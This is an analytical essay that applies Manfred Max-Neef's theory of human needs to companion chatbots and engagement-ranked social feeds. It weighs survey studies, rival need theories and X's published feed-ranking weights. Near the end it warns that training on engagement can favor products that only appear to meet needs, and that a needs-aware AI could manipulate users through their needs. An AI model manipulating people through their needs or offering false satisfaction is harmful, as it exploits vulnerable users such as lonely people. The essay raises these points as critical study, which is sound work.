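# AI products as pseudo-satisfiers or violators of human needs

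## Max-Neef's theory of needs and the five kinds of satisfier

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef held that human needs are few and the same everywhere, but that societies differ in their satisfiers, the practices, relationships and institutions through which people try to meet those needs. Some satisfiers give only the sensation of meeting a need, and some meet one need at the expense of others. Max-Neef was thinking of things like status symbols, insurance and television, but the scheme can readily be applied to chatbots, for example to ask whether an hour's conversation that makes a lonely person feel better has met that person's need for affection.

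Felt satisfaction is the sense, during or just after using a chatbot, that it is meeting a need. Lasting satisfaction is harder to observe. For the need for affection, it would mean that the person has more affection in their life than before, not counting the chatbot. The two often occur together, as after a good dinner with friends. But a product could provide felt satisfaction while leaving the rest of the user's life the same or worse. This is worrying because the user notices the feeling first.

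The question is clearest for two kinds of product. One is the recommender system, software that selects and orders the items a user sees, as in a social media feed. The European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *General Provisions*, defines the term broadly as any wholly or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or determine its order or prominence, including in search results. Companies often train these systems to increase engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, time spent and return visits.

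A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not the maker sold it for that purpose. California's *SB243*, enacted in October 2025, instead defines a companion chatbot partly by its human-like responses and partly by its being "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The drafters presumably meant "able to act as company", but read literally, the phrase makes it true by definition that companion chatbots can meet social needs, which is still in doubt.

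Use of this kind is no longer rare. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, sampled to match the census, conducted before a month-long trial. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had used an AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among these users, 68% had turned to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and only 5% to AI designed for companionship, so a definition based on marketing would miss most of the behaviour. The figures could be somewhat high, because people who sign up for a month of conversations with an AI may be more likely than most to have tried one already. Kirk and colleagues note that researchers still dispute the effects. Some report better mood and less loneliness, while others worry about dependence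 and about AI displacing human company.

Few published studies place feeds or chatbots in Max-Neef's categories. Classifying them requires first getting the categories right, then inferring from evidence that researchers gathered for other purposes.

### A theory from Latin American development work

Max-Neef founded and directed the Development Alternatives Centre in Santiago. In 1985 and 1986, the centre and the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation in Uppsala ran a project on development in Latin America. The team included economists, sociologists, psychiatrists, philosophers and engineers from eight countries. The Spanish report came out in 1986, followed by an English edition, *Human Scale Development* (Max-Neef, Elizalde and Hopenhayn, 1989). Max-Neef (1991) added two later essays in a book with the same title.

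Max-Neef and colleagues developed the theory while Latin American countries were facing foreign debt, hyperinflation and persistent unemployment. They thought that both dominant schools of economic policy had failed there, first the industrialization programmes that a United Nations regional commission had promoted since the 1950s and then the free-market monetarism that displaced them. Their basic postulate was that "Development is about people and not about objects." Gross national product measures the growth of objects, but they wanted a measure of people's quality of life, which in their view depends on whether people can adequately meet their fundamental needs. Like gross national product, hours of use and numbers of messages measure activity without showing what it did for the people engaged in it.

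Grassroots organizations turned this theoretical document into posters and comic books, and Gasper (2023), in *Understanding Max-Neef's model of human needs as a practical toolkit*, found it still in fairly wide use 35 years later. Gasper sees the thinking about satisfiers as Max-Neef's distinctive contribution, and it is also the part that matters most for software.

### Needs, satisfiers and goods

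The nine needs are subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, leisure ("idleness" in some editions), creation, identity and freedom. Max-Neef and colleagues maintained that these are the same in all cultures and historical periods and change only at the pace of human evolution. They conceded that they lacked the evidence to be certain of this, and they relied largely on common sense. They left out transcendence because they did not yet consider it universal, and they described the list as open to improvement. In *Contribuciones de Max Neef et al. a la teoría de las necesidades*, Boltvinik (2024) compared the list with eight other theories of need and found that freedom and identity had the least support in them. Affection, participation and understanding, the needs that feeds and chatbots most obviously address, had more support.

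The needs form a system with almost no ranking. Subsistence comes first because a person has to stay alive, but otherwise needs interact, complement one another and trade off. *Development and human needs* does, however, describe a threshold below which one deprivation becomes so severe that it crowds out every other impulse. Hunger is the clearest case, but Max-Neef adds that a total lack of affection can have the same force and may drive people to self-destruction. On this account, someone who is desperately lonely is in a different position from someone who is a bit short of company, and a satisfier that suits one might suit the other badly.

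A need is also more than a lack. It engages and mobilizes people, so the need to participate is also a potential for participation. *Desarrollo a Escala Humana*, an abridged Spanish text by Max Neef, Elizalde and Hoppenhayn, describes the need for affection as a potential both to receive affection and to give it. The three therefore disliked talk of "satisfying" or "fulfilling" needs, as though a need were only a lack to be filled, and preferred to speak of realizing or actualizing needs over time. In these terms, a lonely person lacks people to care about as well as people who care about them.

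Max-Neef and colleagues argued that each inadequately satisfied need produces its own kind of poverty. Bad education, for example, leads to a poverty of understanding, and marginalizing women, children or minorities leads to a poverty of participation. They also claimed that each poverty generates pathologies, and their standard example was unemployment. It begins as a shortage of income, but if it lasts it strains families, isolates people and erodes their self-esteem, so affection, participation and identity suffer along with subsistence.

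The theory's central distinctions are between needs and satisfiers, and between satisfiers and economic goods. Food and shelter are satisfiers of the need for subsistence, while study and education are satisfiers of the need for understanding. One satisfier can serve several needs, and which ones it serves may depend on how people go about it. A mother who breast-feeds her baby meets its needs for subsistence, protection, affection and identity together, but the authors say that feeding the baby "in a more mechanical fashion" is obviously a different situation. Goods are objects or artifacts that raise or lower the efficiency of a satisfier. Max-Neef mentions books, laboratory instruments and computers among the goods that serve understanding.

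By extension, an app and the model behind it are goods, and a satisfier is a way of using them. Asking a chatbot to find the weak step in an argument is one satisfier, and asking it whether one's ex-partner was entirely to blame is another, although the good is the same. Max-Neef's categories therefore apply to practices that involve ChatGPT or TikTok, each considered in relation to a particular need, rather than to the products themselves. Boltvinik objects that the distinction between goods and satisfiers works mainly when the satisfier is a human activity, since a house, for instance, protects people who just sit in it. This objection matters little here because talking to a chatbot and scrolling are activities.

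Needs, satisfiers and goods also change at different speeds. Needs change as the species does, satisfiers change with history and culture, and goods change with fashion. Max-Neef and colleagues feared that once the production of goods becomes an end in itself, people grow more dependent on goods that no longer serve any need. Their complaint was about industrial capitalism in general. Applying it to a particular product would require showing that use of the product is rising without any corresponding gain.

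### What affection, participation and understanding involve

To show what meeting a need consists of, Max-Neef crossed the nine needs with four modes of existence. Being covers personal or collective attributes. Having covers institutions, norms and tools, though "not in a material sense". Doing covers actions. Interacting covers settings in space and time, and is an admittedly awkward translation of the Spanish verb *estar*, to be somewhere or in some state. The result is a grid of 36 cells. These are the main entries that Max-Neef gives for the three needs in question:

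| Need | Being | Having | Doing | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affection | self-esteem, respect, generosity, receptiveness | friendships, family, partnerships, relationships with nature | expressing emotions, sharing, taking care of, appreciating, making love | privacy, intimacy, home, spaces of togetherness |
| Participation | solidarity, willingness, dedication, respect | rights, responsibilities, duties, work | joining, cooperating, proposing, dissenting, obeying, expressing opinions | parties, associations, churches, neighbourhoods |
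| Understanding | critical conscience, curiosity, discipline, rationality | literature, teachers, method | investigating, studying, experimenting, analysing, meditating | schools, universities, communities, family |

The affection row asks a good deal of the person whose need it is. Generosity is there, and so is taking care of others, alongside anything the person might receive. A companion chatbot plainly gives its user somewhere to express emotions, and it offers privacy. What it offers someone who wants to look after another being is much less clear. The row does contain one entry that helps the chatbot's case: relationships with nature. Max-Neef did not think that affection requires a human being at the other end, so the mere fact that a chatbot is not human cannot rule it out. (A garden, on the other hand, does need tending.)

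Participation takes more than having a say. Max-Neef's matrix of needs lists proposing and dissenting in the same cell as cooperating and obeying, and the neighbouring cell includes both rights and duties. Commenting on a post is a way of expressing an opinion, which is one item on a fairly long list. Max-Neef and colleagues think the most important question about any social environment is how far people can influence the structures that affect their opportunities. A user may post all day in a feed without coming near that kind of influence, but may come quite close by using the same feed to organize a tenants' association.

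Max-Neef's need for understanding (*entendimiento* in the Spanish) is the need to understand the world, not to be understood by other people. The entries in his table make this clear, since they include investigating, experimenting and a critical conscience. In everyday English, though, "I need understanding" can mean a need for sympathy. When a user reports that a chatbot "really understands me", the report therefore relates to affection, if to any need in the table. A chatbot could make a user feel thoroughly understood without teaching them anything, or teach them a great deal about tax law without any warmth.

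Max-Neef calls the matrix illustrative and expects groups in other cultures or periods to fill it in differently. Counting how many of a row's entries a product addresses doesn't measure how well it meets the need, because some entries overlap heavily and a product that addresses only two may still meet it. The matrix is more useful for catching definitions of a need that are too narrow, such as one that equates affection with hearing kind words.

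### How satisfiers fail and succeed

Max-Neef sorts satisfiers into five kinds by their effect on the need they are aimed at and on the other eight. Violators, also called destroyers, are the worst kind. People apply them in the name of some need, but over time violators destroy the possibility of meeting that need and impair others. Max-Neef lists six, all aimed at protection: the arms race, exile, national security doctrine, censorship, bureaucracy and authoritarianism. An arms race, for example, also impairs subsistence, affection, participation and freedom. Max-Neef explains the link to protection by arguing that people become afraid when their need for it is unmet, and frightened people do aberrant things. Violators are always imposed on the people who suffer them.

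This makes "violator" an awkward label for a consumer app. Adults choose to open a feed, and they mostly want affection from an AI companion. Calling a chatbot a violator of affection stretches the category beyond all the original examples. That may be justified, but it should require strong evidence that the chatbot does lasting damage to the person's chances of affection and damages other needs as well. Someone in distress who goes to a chatbot for safety would be closer to the original examples. The protection row of the matrix includes curing, helping and taking care of people, so a bad answer could do the kind of harm the category describes.

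Pseudo-satisfiers give a false sensation of meeting a need. They are less aggressive than violators, but Max-Neef writes that they "may on occasion annul" the possibility of meeting the need later on. The false sensation defines the category and the later harm is only a possibility, so a product can be a pseudo-satisfier without leaving anyone worse off. People generally take up pseudo-satisfiers because of advertising, propaganda or other persuasion. Besides those for affection, participation and understanding, Max-Neef's thirteen examples include status symbols, chauvinistic nationalism, and fashions and fads (identity); charity (subsistence); and medicine that offers "a pill for every ill" (protection).

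Max-Neef's only example for affection is prostitution. He gives no argument for this entry or for most of the others. Presumably his reasoning is that the client gets closeness as a service for as long as the payments continue, and neither side takes on the care or commitment that the affection row describes. A companion app with a monthly subscription clearly resembles this, but the resemblance is weak evidence about the app, because Max-Neef neither argues for the example nor offers evidence about how clients' lives went. The comparison does raise the question of whether the user's sense of closeness comes with any of the giving, sharing and caring that affection involves.

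Max-Neef's scheme lists formal democracy as a pseudo-satisfier of the need for participation. It also lists the ballot as something that does meet that need, though no other. These entries seem to conflict, but they could be reconciled if formal democracy means elections and assemblies that don't affect decisions, while the ballot means a vote that gives citizens some real share in them. If so, the difference depends on what happens after people have their say, and they may be unable to feel it at the time. Likes, polls and comment threads raise the same question of whether taking part affects any decision.

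Max-Neef lists stereotypes and indoctrination as pseudo-satisfiers of understanding. Both give people conclusions, and the comfortable sense of knowing how things are, without any investigation. By inference, a feed that keeps confirming a user's picture of some group could work this way, and so could a chatbot that gives fluent answers to someone who never checks them, though it would take evidence to show that they do. Max-Neef, himself an economist, also lists aggregate economic indicators as a pseudo-satisfier of understanding. A company that reads its engagement figures as proof that users are doing well might be making the same mistake as economists who read those indicators as proof that people are doing well.

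Inhibiting satisfiers meet one need, usually to excess, and in doing so seriously curtail the chances of meeting others. Most grow out of ingrained customs, habits and rituals. In Max-Neef's table, an overprotective family protects its children but inhibits affection, understanding, participation, leisure, identity and freedom. An authoritarian classroom teaches but inhibits participation, creation, identity and freedom. Other examples are paternalism and Taylorist factory work, in which tasks are minutely controlled.

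Commercial television is also on this list, and it is the closest thing in the original tables to a recommender system. It meets the need for leisure but inhibits understanding, creation and identity. Cultural television is listed instead as a synergic satisfier, one that meets a need in a way that helps with others, because it meets the need for leisure and also stimulates understanding. Both kinds use the same device to meet the same need, probably for many of the same viewers, so the difference must come from what the broadcasters put on and why. This fits the general explanation Max-Neef and colleagues give for why one satisfier can have diverse effects, which is that the effects depend on the range of goods a society produces, how it produces them and how it organizes their consumption.

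The television example is a reason not to judge all feeds alike, since choosing the items differently might move the same feed from the inhibiting column to the synergic one. It is also a reason not to call a feed a pseudo-satisfier merely because it takes up people's evenings. Max-Neef never claimed that the leisure of commercial television is fake. Someone who laughs at videos for two hours has had some leisure, possibly too much, and the question to investigate is how those two hours affected their other needs. Feeds have to be judged one need at a time, because the same feed might still be a pseudo-satisfier of participation for a user who goes there to take part in public life.

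Singular satisfiers meet one need and do not affect the others. They typically come from institutions, as with food programmes, curative medicine, insurance, the ballot and guided tours. Max-Neef also lists gifts, as a singular satisfier of affection. The label is not a criticism. If a conversation with a chatbot gives a lonely person real comfort for an evening and does not affect their friendships, judgement or sleep, it may be fairer to call it a modest singular satisfier than a pseudo-satisfier.

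Synergic satisfiers do the most good. Breast-feeding is the model case. Popular education aims at understanding and also promotes protection, participation, creation, identity and freedom. Democratic community organizations aim at participation, and Max-Neef credits them with also stimulating protection, leisure, creation, identity, freedom and affection, which develops as a by-product of running something together.

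Rearranged by target need, the original examples look like this. Violators have no column, because all of them aim at protection.

| Target need | Pseudo-satisfier | Inhibiting | Singular | Synergic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affection | prostitution | none | gifts | none |
| Participation | formal democracy | none | the ballot | direct democracy, democratic community organizations |
| Understanding | stereotypes, indoctrination, aggregate economic indicators | authoritarian classroom | none | popular education, meditation |
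| Leisure | none | commercial television | sports spectacles, guided tours | cultural television, educational games |

The affection row has only one false satisfier and one small genuine one, because Max-Neef and colleagues were writing about development policy, which rarely deals with friendship. Companion chatbots, whose main business is affection, therefore have to be judged by the definitions rather than the original examples. The examples are a better guide to feeds, since they include television and democracy, which raise many of the same issues.

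Max-Neef also distinguishes satisfiers by where they come from. He regards violators, pseudo-satisfiers, inhibiting satisfiers and singular satisfiers as coming from outside civil society, usually imposed, induced, ritualized or institutionalized from the top. Synergic satisfiers tend to grow out of what communities decide to do for themselves, although a state may help. Companies design feeds and chatbots centrally and advertise them, so by this reasoning these products are unlikely to be synergic. But cultural television and preventive medicine both count as synergic, and neither is obviously grassroots. Singular satisfiers also usually come from above, yet they do no harm. The fact that a company built a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of how using it affects a lonely person.

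## How to tell real from simulated satisfaction

Max-Neef defined the five kinds of satisfier by their effects and left it to groups of citizens to decide, in discussion, which kind a particular satisfier belonged to. That works less well when a satisfier produces a convincing feeling, because the feeling may be all that the people in the room have to go on. Researchers could do better by collecting evidence on four questions about a given person, practice and need:

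1. Does the person feel, during or just after use, that the practice meets the need?
2. Does the person's life meet the need better than before, on a measure taken apart from the product?
3. If not, does the person keep coming back anyway?
4. What happens to the person's other needs?

The following table shows the pattern of answers to these questions that fits each kind. The table is original to this report and based on the definitions. Max-Neef proposed neither the table nor the questions.

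| Kind | Felt satisfaction | Lasting satisfaction | Demand without lasting satisfaction | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violator | possible, especially early on | falls over time | yes, or use is compulsory | impaired |
| Pseudo-satisfier | yes | no gain, sometimes a loss | yes | any answer |
| Inhibiting satisfier | yes | gain | does not arise | impaired |
| Singular satisfier | usually | gain | does not arise | about the same |
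| Synergic satisfier | usually, though perhaps not at first | gain | does not arise | helped |

The criterion of persistent demand separates pseudo-satisfiers from products that simply don't work. Someone who tries a companion app for two evenings, finds it hollow and deletes it has used a product that doesn't work. Max-Neef has no name for this, presumably because it is obvious why people give up on useless things. It is harder to explain why someone keeps using an app without gaining anything lasting. Even then, they may simply find it entertaining. An app that does nothing for affection is a pseudo-satisfier of affection only for users who feel that it gives them affection.

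Lasting satisfaction is the hardest of these to measure, and "apart from the product" can mean two things. On a strict reading, researchers exclude the chatbot and ask whether there is more affection in the rest of the person's life. By that test, a happily married man whose friendships and family ties had not changed since the wedding would show no gain, yet nobody would call his marriage a pseudo-satisfier. On a looser reading, researchers use a general measure, such as a loneliness questionnaire that does not mention the product, and count any effect the product has on the result. This would capture the benefit of the marriage, and also that of a chatbot whose comfort carried over into the rest of the day. The strict reading is fair only if a chatbot cannot itself supply affection, which is disputed, so it seems best to collect both measures and report them separately.

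### One nightly hour, two people

Suppose a 78-year-old widower lives alone and his children have moved abroad. Every night from nine to ten he talks to a chatbot about his day, his late wife and football, instead of watching television as he used to, and he feels better for it. If after three months he is less lonely on the general questionnaire but sees other people as rarely as ever, the hour is a singular satisfier of affection on the looser measure. If the chatbot has also led him to ring his sister on Sundays and cook a proper dinner, the hour is synergic. If he is just as lonely as before but would hate to miss the hour, it looks more like a pseudo-satisfier, although a fairly harmless one.

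Suppose a 20-year-old student spends the same hour with the same chatbot, and perhaps types much the same things, but has stopped seeing her friends, who meet at nine. She feels better afterwards too, but by the end of term her friends no longer invite her. For affection, the hour is now the worse kind of pseudo-satisfier, which makes the need harder to meet later. If she spends the time on organic chemistry and actually learns some, the same evenings are an inhibiting satisfier of understanding.

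Most of the difference comes from displacement, meaning what each of them would otherwise have done at nine o'clock. A student with plenty of friends may lose nothing by missing one evening a week, and the widower may start turning down his neighbour's invitations because they clash with his hour with the chatbot. So chatbots aren't necessarily good for widowers or bad for students, and whoever classifies the practice has to check again later because the right label can change.

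*Manfred Max Neef's Human Scale Development and Geoethics* (Cameron, 2023) describes an extension of the theory by Jolibert and colleagues, who call a satisfier "divergent" if it meets some people's needs but compromises other people's. Measurements of the student alone would not show that the student's friends have lost a friend.

### Null effects and comparisons

Suppose researchers give a companion chatbot to a few hundred people for a month and find no change in their average loneliness. The result bears only on lasting satisfaction, and may be weak evidence even about that, so it doesn't show that the comfort was fake.

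An average can hide effects that cancel out. If 30% of participants become 4 points less lonely, another 30% become 4 points lonelier and the rest stay the same, the average change is zero. An average can also dilute an effect. If only one participant in five was lonely at the start, and those people improve by 5 points while the others stay the same, the average improvement is 1 point. A trial that can reliably detect only changes of 2 points or more will probably miss it. Some people may also show no change because the chatbot kept them from getting lonelier as their circumstances got worse. A control group would reveal this, but comparing the same people before and after would not.

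To make a good case that a chatbot is a pseudo-satisfier, researchers would need to find that users felt it met their need for affection and kept using it by choice. They would also need an estimate precise enough to rule out a worthwhile lasting benefit. If participants never felt comforted and opened the app only because the study paid them, a lack of benefit would suggest that the app was dull rather than a pseudo-satisfier.

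The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. A chatbot may do better than an hour alone simply because it gives people something to do. Comparing it with a conversation with a stranger tests whether a human adds anything when there is no shared history. Comparing it with an evening with a friend tests it against what critics say it replaces. A chatbot could do better than time alone, as well as a stranger and worse than a friend, so three studies could reach different conclusions and all be correct.

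The relevant comparison for the widower is an hour alone or in front of the television, while for the student it is time with her friends. A town council that wants to replace volunteer visitors with chatbots should compare the two, preferably for longer than a month. The visitors begin as strangers but may become friends with the people they visit, so a short trial could easily make the chatbot look like a better substitute than it is.

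### Two rival accounts of need

Many psychologists who study technology use Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, in which people have three psychological needs. Autonomy is feeling that one's actions are one's own choice, competence is feeling effective at what one does, and relatedness is feeling close to others and cared for by them. A desire qualifies as a need only if people's wellbeing depends on satisfying it.

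Vansteenkiste and Ryan, in *On Psychological Growth and Vulnerability*, use both the satisfaction and the frustration of needs to explain why people can flourish but are also vulnerable to defensiveness, aggression and ill-being. Researchers in this tradition often measure the two on separate scales, because little satisfaction is not the same as much frustration. A widower whom nobody visits has little relatedness satisfaction, while a student whose friends have begun to leave her out has relatedness frustration. The student could even score high on both scales if she feels cared for by a chatbot and rejected by her friends. A single scale from lonely to connected would put her somewhere in the middle, and researchers would miss both her satisfaction and her frustration.

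Since this theory defines needs in terms of feelings, it leaves little room for false satisfaction. Someone who feels cared for has, to that extent, satisfied the need for relatedness. But a person can feel cared for in one relationship and still be lonely in general, and Sahandi and Banks (2026) found signs of this in *Self-Expansion Through AI*. They reanalysed a survey of 467 American and British adults who talked to AI for social purposes, and sorted them into five profiles that ranged from treating the AI as a useful object to feeling intimately bonded with it. Relatedness satisfaction rose steadily along this range, but loneliness was only weakly associated with it. They conclude that AI meets immediate relational needs but may not resolve people's disconnection from one another. The survey measured people only once, so it cannot show whether the bonds failed to reduce loneliness or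 whether lonelier people formed stronger bonds and then benefited. It does suggest that researchers should not substitute a relatedness score for a loneliness score.

Self-determination theory is also a poor guide to whether Max-Neef's need for understanding is being met. The closest need in the theory is competence, but a student whose chatbot wrote her essay may feel highly competent without having learned anything.

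Len Doyal and Ian Gough define needs by harm rather than feelings. In their 1991 theory, which Gough restates in *Sufficiency as a Value Standard*, people need something if going without it would cause them serious harm, meaning "fundamental disablement in the pursuit of one's vision of the good". They argue that health and autonomy are the two basic needs because people require both, whatever their vision of the good. Autonomy involves being able to act and to reflect critically on one's circumstances, and a person can lack that ability while feeling free. Affection falls under "significant primary relationships", one of the intermediate needs that support health and autonomy in every culture.

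For Gough, a person's need for clean water depends on facts about human bodies and the water, while a preference for Bowie over the Beatles depends on the person's attitudes. An investigator following this approach would pay little attention to how the widower feels at ten o'clock and would ask whether he is healthier and better able to act than he would otherwise have been. By this standard, if the nightly hour with the chatbot wards off depression, it serves his health whether or not the chatbot cares about him.

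Gough also argues that one need cannot substitute for another. More education does not help someone who is ill from lack of vitamin C, and by the same reasoning the student's chemistry does not make up for her friends. Gough describes needs as satiable too, meaning that each additional amount of a satisfier contributes less, until the benefit levels off. A chatbot should therefore do more for the widower than for someone with plenty of company. If a user's hours keep rising long after the benefit has levelled off, something other than the need is probably driving the increase.

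Gough thinks the two theories agree closely about what people need, and pairs relatedness with participation in society. They differ more over what counts as evidence. A self-determination theorist can rely on a questionnaire about feelings, while a follower of Doyal and Gough would want to know about the person's health and what they can do. Kermavnar, Avsec and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need*, criticize the inconsistent ways researchers have developed and validated these questionnaires, so two studies that both report "need satisfaction" may have measured different things.

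Cameron reports that Max-Neef's theory differs from Doyal and Gough's in treating needs as potentials as well as deprivations. If the widower were in good health, got about easily and felt cared for, but had nobody to look after, Doyal and Gough might find little wrong, and he could score well for relatedness. On Max-Neef's view, part of his capacity for affection would be going unused.

### Whether affection requires another who cares

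In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that friendship must be mutual. Nobody is friends with wine, he argues, because wine cannot return the affection and it would be absurd to wish it well. A modern follower could say much the same about chatbots, which can please their users but have nothing at stake in how the users' lives go.

In *Can Chatbot Friendships Make Us Happy?*, the philosopher Michael Meyer defends a related position that rests more on understanding than on concern. He describes a true friend as a kind of "second self", in whom a person can come to see and become a better version of themselves. Such a friend has to recognize the other's emotions and motives and know when to criticize and when to praise. Meyer does not think that generating the next plausible word amounts to this understanding, and he suspects that nobody can truly understand human emotions without having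 felt something very similar. He offers little support for the last claim. A good doctor can presumably understand a kind of pain she has never had, and an argument from what chatbots fail to understand may weaken as they improve. Their lack of concern seems to be a stronger argument, because a chatbot could predict the widower's every mood and still lose nothing if he died.

By contrast, Sahandi and Banks regard bonds with AI as actual meaning-making and valid subjective experience, and reject the description of them as "simulative errors". They build on *Toward an Agent-Agnostic Transmission Model* (Banks and de Graaf, 2020), which presents a theory of communication that assigns roles such as sender and receiver according to what an agent does, whether it is human or machine. On this theory, the meaning machines make may be "different from but not lesser than" the meaning humans make.

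However, this claim relies on a broad definition. Banks and de Graaf say that a system makes meaning whenever it extracts information from a signal, assigns value in the process, and responds. A spam filter arguably does that. Banks and de Graaf are also writing about communication, and they do not argue that machines can be friends or give affection. So one can accept that the widower and his chatbot really communicate and still doubt that the bond meets his need.

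Sahandi and Banks found that people could reach deep companionship with an AI without believing that it had feelings or consciousness, which is evidence against the idea that users are simply fooled. Such users presumably don't think the AI loves them. If their satisfaction is false, they must be wrong about something else, such as how well their lives now meet the need for affection.

Max-Neef's matrix offers some support to each side. Its affection row includes relationships with nature, and since a hillside cannot return affection, affection in general cannot require reciprocity, even if friendship does. But the row also includes taking care of others. Unless a chatbot has some welfare of its own, the widower cannot benefit or harm it, whereas he could benefit a tomato plant by tending it.

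This argument can't settle the classification. Meyer may be right that chatbots are not friends, but Max-Neef says that gifts meet the need for affection, and gifts aren't friends either. Meyer himself allows that dogs and empathetic Uber drivers do people good without being friends in the full sense. Banks may also be right that the bonds are not a mistake. But people who hold stereotypes are also sincerely making meaning, and Max-Neef still lists stereotypes as pseudo-satisfiers of understanding. The argument does matter for deciding whether to count the chatbot itself towards the affection in someone's life, which is the reason to report lasting satisfaction both with and without it.

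Meyer also fears that chatbots will distort people's ideas of friendship, as he thinks pornography distorts their ideas of sexuality. Researchers could test this worry more directly. If he is right, regular users should become less patient with friends who are busy, tired or cross. That would matter for affection even if the conversations did users some good.

### Objections to the scheme

Boltvinik doubts that the distinction between goods and satisfiers holds outside human activities. He also observes that many of Max-Neef's satisfiers are only grammatical variants of goods. For example, "literature" is a satisfier and books are goods, though they are practically the same thing. He also finds it odd to classify human relationships under "having". The last two points make the distinction somewhat harder to apply to companion chatbots. A book helps someone to study, but a companion chatbot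 is itself the other party to the relationship, so the good and the satisfier are harder to tell apart. Some users may also take comfort merely from knowing that the chatbot is there, which is hardly an activity. The best reply is probably to treat "having it available" as another way of using the product, and to collect evidence about that too.

Boltvinik also disputes several of the original classifications. He thinks the authoritarian classroom doesn't teach adequately, and so belongs with the pseudo-satisfiers rather than the inhibiting satisfiers. Exile, which Max-Neef calls a violator, can be effective protection and is sometimes the only protection available, though it seriously harms other needs. Under the four questions, exile would be an inhibiting satisfier in such cases. These disagreements suggest that Max-Neef's examples are less reliable than his definitions, and that evidence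 about lasting satisfaction could change many of the labels. Boltvinik nevertheless calls the classification very suggestive and potentially useful for development projects.

Gasper defends the model on practical grounds, pointing out that Max-Neef used its concepts as tools for investigating how people live and how they might live instead. According to Cameron, Gasper treats being, having, doing and interacting as prompts for discussion rather than exact building blocks of reality, and thinks communities can make good use of the matrix whatever its philosophical imperfections. This is a sound defence of the model as a source of useful questions. For example, the affection row can prompt a product designer to ask what a chatbot gives its user to take care of. But a useful prompt can still lead to a wrong classification, and a regulator who wants to restrict a product as a "violator" needs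 evidence that the label is correct.

The most serious objection to the idea of false satisfaction is that it can be used to justify paternalism. The widower says that his evenings are better, and it seems presumptuous for a researcher to tell him otherwise. Mainstream economists would largely agree with him, since they judge wellbeing by how far people satisfy their preferences, and he evidently prefers the chatbot. Gough replies that companies and social conditions shape people's preferences, so they cannot be the final standard. That is a reason to investigate further even when people keep using a product, but it doesn't show that the widower is mistaken.

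Gough guards against paternalism mainly by separating needs from satisfiers. Everyone needs food, but no theory of need can determine which cuisine they should eat. To settle disputes about satisfiers, Gough recommends a "dual strategy" that combines experts' knowledge with the experience of the people whose needs are at stake, in a debate as free of vested interests as possible. In the widower's case, researchers could contribute what they know about loneliness, and he could describe what his evenings used to be like. Gough concedes that power and interests will get in the way in practice. *Human scale sustainable development* (2023), a chapter that combines Max-Neef's needs with sustainability, likewise judges the approach worth its risks but expects tension with individual freedom in capitalist societies.

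Max-Neef's own theory contains a partial answer. Freedom is one of the nine needs, and paternalism is an inhibiting satisfier, which protects people at the expense of their understanding, participation, freedom and identity. Anyone who takes away the widower's chatbot "for his own good" has to count those losses and explain what the widower will do at nine o'clock instead. Calling his satisfaction false is a factual claim that he can examine and reject. If researchers show him that people like him are no less lonely after a year, and he still wants his hour, he is no longer under an illusion. The case for stepping in is stronger when users are children, or when a company has designed its product to be hard to leave.

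### Needs-aware AI

Human and Watkins (2022) propose "needs-aware" AI, whose developers would consider needs when they design, run and evaluate it. They define a need as something necessary for a person, organization or society to function well, and they distinguish needs from satisfiers much as Max-Neef does. For example, better nutrition is a need, and carrots are one way to meet it. They consider most current AI "needs-blind". It may help people meet their needs, but mainly as a side effect, because companies build it for commercial success and have no systematic way to assess needs.

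They also suggest some technical starting points, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl's formulas for the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. Suppose the widower uses the chatbot and has become less lonely. The probability of necessity is the chance that he would have stayed as lonely without it. For a lonely man who doesn't use a chatbot, the probability of sufficiency is the chance that using one would make him less lonely. Both depend on what would have happened otherwise, which a count of his messages can't show, so estimating them takes either a well-chosen comparison group or strong assumptions.

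Human and Watkins acknowledge that they do not settle how to define needs, which needs should come first, how to measure whether a system has met them, or how to balance one person's needs against society's. They also note that an AI might infer from someone's behaviour that it is meeting a need when the person disagrees, but they give no rule for deciding who is right. Watkins and Human (2022), in *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, add that whoever defines needs gains power over others, because calling something a need makes the alternatives seem unacceptable. They cite the philosopher Stephen McLeod, who has questioned whether people can know their own needs. If they can't, asking users is not enough, but it is hard to see why a company's model should decide instead.

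The four questions would fill one of these gaps by giving a way to check whether a system has met a need, but they would also increase the risk of manipulation. To learn whether the widower is less lonely overall, the company would have to know about his sister, his neighbour and his evenings before the chatbot. Human and Watkins warn that a system with this kind of knowledge could manipulate people through their needs, for instance by offering to meet a need only if the user does something in return, or by persuading users that they need something else. Independent researchers could collect the same information with the widower's consent and give the company only the overall results.

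## Why training on engagement can favor false satisfaction

The company behind the widower's chatbot knows how many messages he sent, how he rated the replies and whether he came back the next evening, and it can train its software on that data. It has no record of whether he is less lonely than he was in March. Training on this data can lead to false satisfaction even if nobody intends to deceive him. Training on clicks can't distinguish a product that meets a need from one that only seems to if both get the same clicks, and it will favor the second if that one gets more.

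### How a feed ranker scores a post

The social network X, formerly Twitter, published much of the code for its "For You" feed in 2026. In the documentation for the May release, X (2026) describes how the feed works. When someone opens the app, the software fetches a record of what that person recently liked, answered and shared. It gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from the rest of the site, and removes duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. For each remaining post, a neural network estimates the probability that this person will take each of fifteen actions, which include liking, replying, reposting, watching the video and lingering, but also muting, blocking and reporting. The software then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

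score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

The weights are positive for welcome actions and negative for unwelcome ones. After a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by one author, the feed shows the highest-scoring posts.

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added its working weights on 13 August. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions. The weights include 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, 0.004 for each second of viewing and −234 for a report. These weights multiply predictions about one viewer, and rare actions need large weights because their probabilities are small. One report therefore does not cancel 468 likes, although many people concluded that it does.

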